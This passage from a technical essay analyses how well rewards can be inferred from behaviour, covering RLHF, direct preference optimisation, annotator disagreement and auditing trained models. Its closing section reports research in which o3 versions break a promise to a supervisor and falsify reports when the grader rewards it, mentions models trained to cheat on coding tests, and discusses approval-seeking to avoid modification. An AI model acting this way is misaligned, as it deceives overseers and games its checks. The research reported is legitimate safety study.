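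Learning how a demonstrator plans can also give worse results than assuming it correctly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98 per cent of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues attribute the loss to the network's approximate planning and expect better networks to reduce it. When the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the exact algorithm's assumption was wrong and it recovered only 9 per cent.

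To learn a design rule this way, an observer would need many rewards from the same designer, or from designers who work alike, and the objective behind each reward. The observer would have to learn those objectives from a source other than the rewards.

### Looking beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and calling fits both. Knowing which program Alice runs could settle the question, because one estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they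 are bad.

Reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which neural activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Designers often leave more accessible evidence, such as planning documents, discarded versions of the reward and the tests they ran. A test that checks the battery level suggests that the designer cares about charging, even if charging isn't part of the reward. Designers' judgements can also differ from the rewards they write. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing people's actions with their judgements of actions. If the two have different biases, the differences between them can help to identify those biases, but the observer has to assume that both reflect the same preferences.

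Written explanations also require trust. The comment "park the robot out of the way" above reward A is evidence for the parking objective over the door objective if the designer wrote it to explain the code. If it was written to satisfy a reviewer, it may reflect what the reviewer wanted to hear more than the designer's objective.

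## Applying the analysis to reward models and language models

Nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a pretrained language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write responses that score highly. Many methods treat this as a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

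With a learned reward model, the designer does not set the reward values directly. The designer's objective reaches the learner through the instructions to annotators, the annotators' judgement and the reward model's fit, and each can distort it.

### Shifts that depend on the prompt

The usual model of an annotator is the noisy rater from the earlier sections with $\beta=1$, which in this field goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. Now add any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

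$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x),$$
$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+f(x)-r(x,y_2)-f(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change the differences between the rewards, so every predicted preference stays the same. Suppose a clear answer has a reward of 2 and a vague answer has a reward of 1. The model predicts that annotators will choose the clear answer 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards are 102 and 101, or −48 and −49, the prediction is still 73 per cent.

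Unlimited comparisons determine the reward up to one constant per prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses to that prompt. Each link in the chain gives the difference in reward between two responses. If no chain connects two groups of responses, each group has its own free constant.

The shift is potential shaping in a one-step environment, with a potential of $-f(x)$ on the prompt and zero at the end of the episode. In the earlier lookup table, all starting states had to share one potential because the raters also compared trajectories with different starts. Here annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant.

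Shifting the scores of all responses to one prompt by the same amount does no harm when a language model is choosing between those responses. But developers also use reward scores to pick the best examples from a large collection or to send low-scoring responses to a human. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt provide no basis for either use, because such a shift can move all the responses to one prompt above or below all the responses to another.

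Long conversations pose a further problem because each reply influences the next prompt. Suppose that the shift $f(x)$ is 5 for messages from angry customers and 0 for all others. Comparing two replies to the same message would not reveal this. Yet a model trained to maximise the total reward over a conversation would gain 5 each time it made a customer angry. A full shaping term would cancel this gain, but a shift based only on the current prompt does not.

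Limited data leaves much more than the shift undetermined. Liu and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model, and LLaMA 7B provides 4,096 such features. A thousand comparisons give at most a thousand independent feature differences, so there are at least 3,096 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction for those comparisons. Many of these changes would still affect predictions for new responses.

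### One reward per class in direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt-dependent freedom in 2023 to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard training maximises, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. If the reference model gave all responses the same probability, this would be the entropy-maximising agent again. The best policy is

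$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the step that follows. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Direct preference optimisation puts the remaining log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward and trains the policy to predict the annotators' choices.

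This amounts to choosing one reward from each class. The log ratio, call it $\hat r$, always satisfies

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=1.$$

Adding $f(x)$ to $\hat r$ would multiply the sum by $e^{f(x)/\lambda}$, so exactly one member of each class meets the condition. This member is the counterpart of the log policy, which was the reward that gave every state a value of zero. Suppose the clear and vague answers are the only two responses, the reference model gives the clear one 20 per cent of the time, and $\lambda=1$.

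| Response | Reward | Reference model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.70 |
| vague | 1 | 80% | 60% | −0.30 |

The log ratios are the original rewards minus 1.30, so their difference is still 1.

The trained model still prefers the vague answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine such cases. They prove that the best policy gives the preferred response $y_w$ more often than the other response $y_l$ only if

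$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\lambda}.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is −1.39 and the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss in direct preference optimisation is lowest when the policy predicts a 73 per cent preference for the clear answer. That happens when the log ratios differ by 1, which gives the clear answer a probability of 40 per cent, as in reward-based training. The two methods therefore share an optimum, and the condition determines whether that optimum favours the response people prefer. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods have different objectives when the condition fails, but their own equations support only this narrower claim.

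Actual training can miss this optimum. If the data contain one label per pair, the clear answer wins every comparison in which it appears, and the loss keeps falling as the log ratios move apart without limit. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant that avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap. Yang and colleagues point out that training also slows as the policy improves. In the example, the weight on a pair that the clear answer won falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 when both answers are equally likely. If the reference model favoured the vague answer by 5 on the log scale, the weight at that point would be 0.007. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that makes the preferred response the likelier one. The trained model's log ratios would then no longer reveal the reward, because a probability above 50 per cent for the clear answer would imply a reward difference of more than 1.39.

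Anyone inferring the reward from a trained model therefore also needs the reference model and knowledge of the training method. An observer with only the trained model would see 60 per cent vague answers and conclude that the reward favoured vagueness.

The data also have to cover the responses in question. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that direct preference optimisation needs data covering every response that any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning, which generates new responses during training, needs data covering only what the best policy produces. Even then, a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores a response unlike any that annotators have compared.

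### Annotators who disagree

Both methods assume that one reward function explains all the choices. Companies usually collect comparisons from many people and often pool them without recording who made which. Suppose annotators choose a blunt answer over a tactful one half the time. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer bluntness and the other half tact. If the reward differences in the second case are 3 and −3, the two halves choose the blunt answer 95 and 5 per cent of the time, and the average is again 50 per cent.

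*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous two-way comparisons reveal only the average preference. They can't show whether people differ consistently or would have answered "neither" if they had been allowed to. Developers would want to treat these cases differently, for instance by offering two versions of the assistant in the first case and having it express no preference in the second.

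A single reward fitted to a group with conflicting preferences may describe no one in it. In an example from *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), one simulated annotator favours values close to −2.5 and another favours values around 2.5, and the model fitted to their pooled choices matches neither annotator.

The fitted reward isn't the average of people's rewards either, because each comparison counts only once, however strong the annotator's preference. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first response by 2 and 40 per cent prefer the second by 4. The average reward is 0.4 higher for the second response. But annotators choose the first response in 54 per cent of comparisons, so the fitted reward is 0.14 higher for the first.

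*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods, including most practical ones, cannot recover from anonymous data how much reward differences vary between annotators. Two labels from the same person are enough to make it possible. A person who answers twice will give the same answer 50 per cent of the time if all annotators are indifferent about bluntness and answer at random, but 91 per cent of the time if the group is split into the two camps. This assumes that people's errors are independent, which is doubtful if they remember their first answer.

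Rankings help for the same reason. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences cannot identify a mixture of annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison comes out even, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. The full rankings show that nobody in the divided group ranks b first or last. A designer looking for a compromise would want to know this, but can't learn it from the pooled comparisons.

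### Recovering a training objective from a model's outputs

An outside observer may have access only to the finished language model and the one it started from, not to the comparisons or the reward model. The formula behind direct preference optimisation suggests using the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. If training reached its optimum, this log ratio equals the reward divided by $\lambda$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

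Several groups have tried to estimate such a reward from samples of text. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for models trained on five published reward models.

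| Work | Models | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | seven, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters | pairs of responses to toxic prompts, and a test on helpfulness | spread of the rewards that remain probable |
| Patel and colleagues | four, with 135 to 410 million parameters | 20,000 pairs for each model family | size of the feasible set; STARC distance from the true reward |
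| Beigi and colleagues | mainly Llama-2-7B | sets of one response from the trained model and four from the original | agreement with the true reward, but no measure of ambiguity |

Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features and compute a probability distribution over the weights. They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The share of pairs that the inferred reward ranked correctly hardly changed, from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent.

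The fall of 701 is smaller than it sounds because it is spread over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If there is one weight for each, the average variance fell by about 29 per cent and the standard deviation by 16 per cent. Splitting the same data into rounds should not narrow the posterior, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in one round or five. The fall must therefore come from extra data or from the approximation that Bou and colleagues use.

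That approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity in question. If two features always agree in the data, like the two sensors in the lava experiment, the data determine only the sum of their weights. One weight could rise by 100 and the other fall by 100 without changing any prediction, yet an approximation with independent weights has to give each one a small variance. A falling log-determinant is therefore weak evidence that fewer rewards remain possible.

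In a more persuasive, practical test, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model on the inferred rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model produced broken fragments that avoided toxic words only because they had almost no content. With rewards from later rounds, it produced fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

Patel and colleagues focus on pairs that the inferred reward misranks or scores almost equally. They require a larger reward gap between the two responses in these pairs and prove that this shrinks the feasible set. But the extra constraint comes from the method, not from new observations. With a linear reward, it doesn't rule out any ordering of responses, because weights that rank every pair correctly will meet any required gap when multiplied by a large enough number.

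Their measurements show that a smaller set of rewards can be further from the true reward. On a scale from 0 to 2, the STARC distance from the true reward was 0.71 for the ordinary maximum-entropy method. For the new method, it was 0.63 when true toxicity labels were used to find mistakes and 0.82 without those labels. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the lowest distance, but their results table contradicts this. That version was, however, the best at classifying responses as toxic or harmless. In the retraining test, rewards from the new method reduced toxic responses to 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard inference and 4 per cent for the true reward.

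Their distance also removes only one constant for the whole data set, whereas comparisons leave the reward undetermined up to a separate constant for each prompt. Some of the remaining distance may therefore reflect differences that no comparison could reveal.

Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the response from the trained model in each set of five. If the network did this perfectly, its output would be the log ratio of the two models' probabilities plus an arbitrary amount for each prompt. They aim only to find a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. The inferred reward's rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. Models retrained on the inferred reward won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons against the originals, where 50 would mean that a judge couldn't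 tell them apart. More data helped up to a point, with an increase from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

Retraining on similar prompts can't distinguish between rewards that agree on those prompts. Direct preference optimisation on the same pairs came even closer to the original model, with a win rate of 49.6 per cent, compared with 48.1, without learning a separate reward. A harder test would use responses that neither model tends to produce, because the data constrain the reward least on those.

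Beigi and colleagues also split their inferred reward into features to find the ones behind undesirable behaviour, such as padding answers. A score based on these features separated bad examples from others well, but the method first needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the behaviour. It can therefore explain a suspected flaw more easily than it can reveal an unknown one.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the true reward, so they could check the recovered reward against it. An auditor of a commercial model couldn't make that check, and might not know whether the model's training had reached the optimum that the formula assumes. Even if the auditor recovered the toxicity classifier perfectly, it wouldn't reveal why the developer used it.

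### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A similar problem arises in inferring what a trained model is pursuing, rather than what its designer wanted. Suppose an automatic grader scores a model's code. One model tries to do what the user wants, and another tries to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both write the same code and receive the same reward. More training data therefore don't change the odds between the two explanations, as with the parking and door designers.

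Varied training tasks would help with the robot and its charger but may not help here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will adapt to each new task and keep scoring well. The two models behave differently when the grader makes a mistake, but the one that follows the grader gets the higher reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, including memos, articles and transcripts, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved, so that the copies would have no behaviour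 to imitate.

The documents had to name two parties with opposed preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models seemed to treat it as shared by others. A model that served users might then adopt the grader's style because the grader's preference suggested that users liked it too.

If $R_1$ is the rate of some behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is the rate when the preferences are the other way round, the measure is

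$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most tests, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, as the model had initially favoured the grader.

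They then studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
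|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The measure $\Delta$ rose from 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one on harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the late version probably hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

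Further support came from two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In conflicts between the grader and another party, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

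The added beliefs, rather than the reward, provided the evidence that distinguished the two objectives. The documents created a conflict that the run hadn't presented clearly, much as a second environment can distinguish rewards that agree in the first.

The method measures copies of the model that were given the documents, so the result applies to the original model only if the documents changed nothing else that matters. A small $\Delta$ may mean that a model doesn't favour the grader, or that it failed to recall the documents during the task. The finding that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and the effect was weak on some sets of tasks.

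Models that follow the grader may also differ in why they do so. One may seek approval for its own sake, while another may seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because both respond to beliefs about what the grader rewards. They note that the second kind would have no reason to seek approval from a grader that could no longer affect it. Documents describing such a grader might therefore distinguish the two, provided the model believed them.
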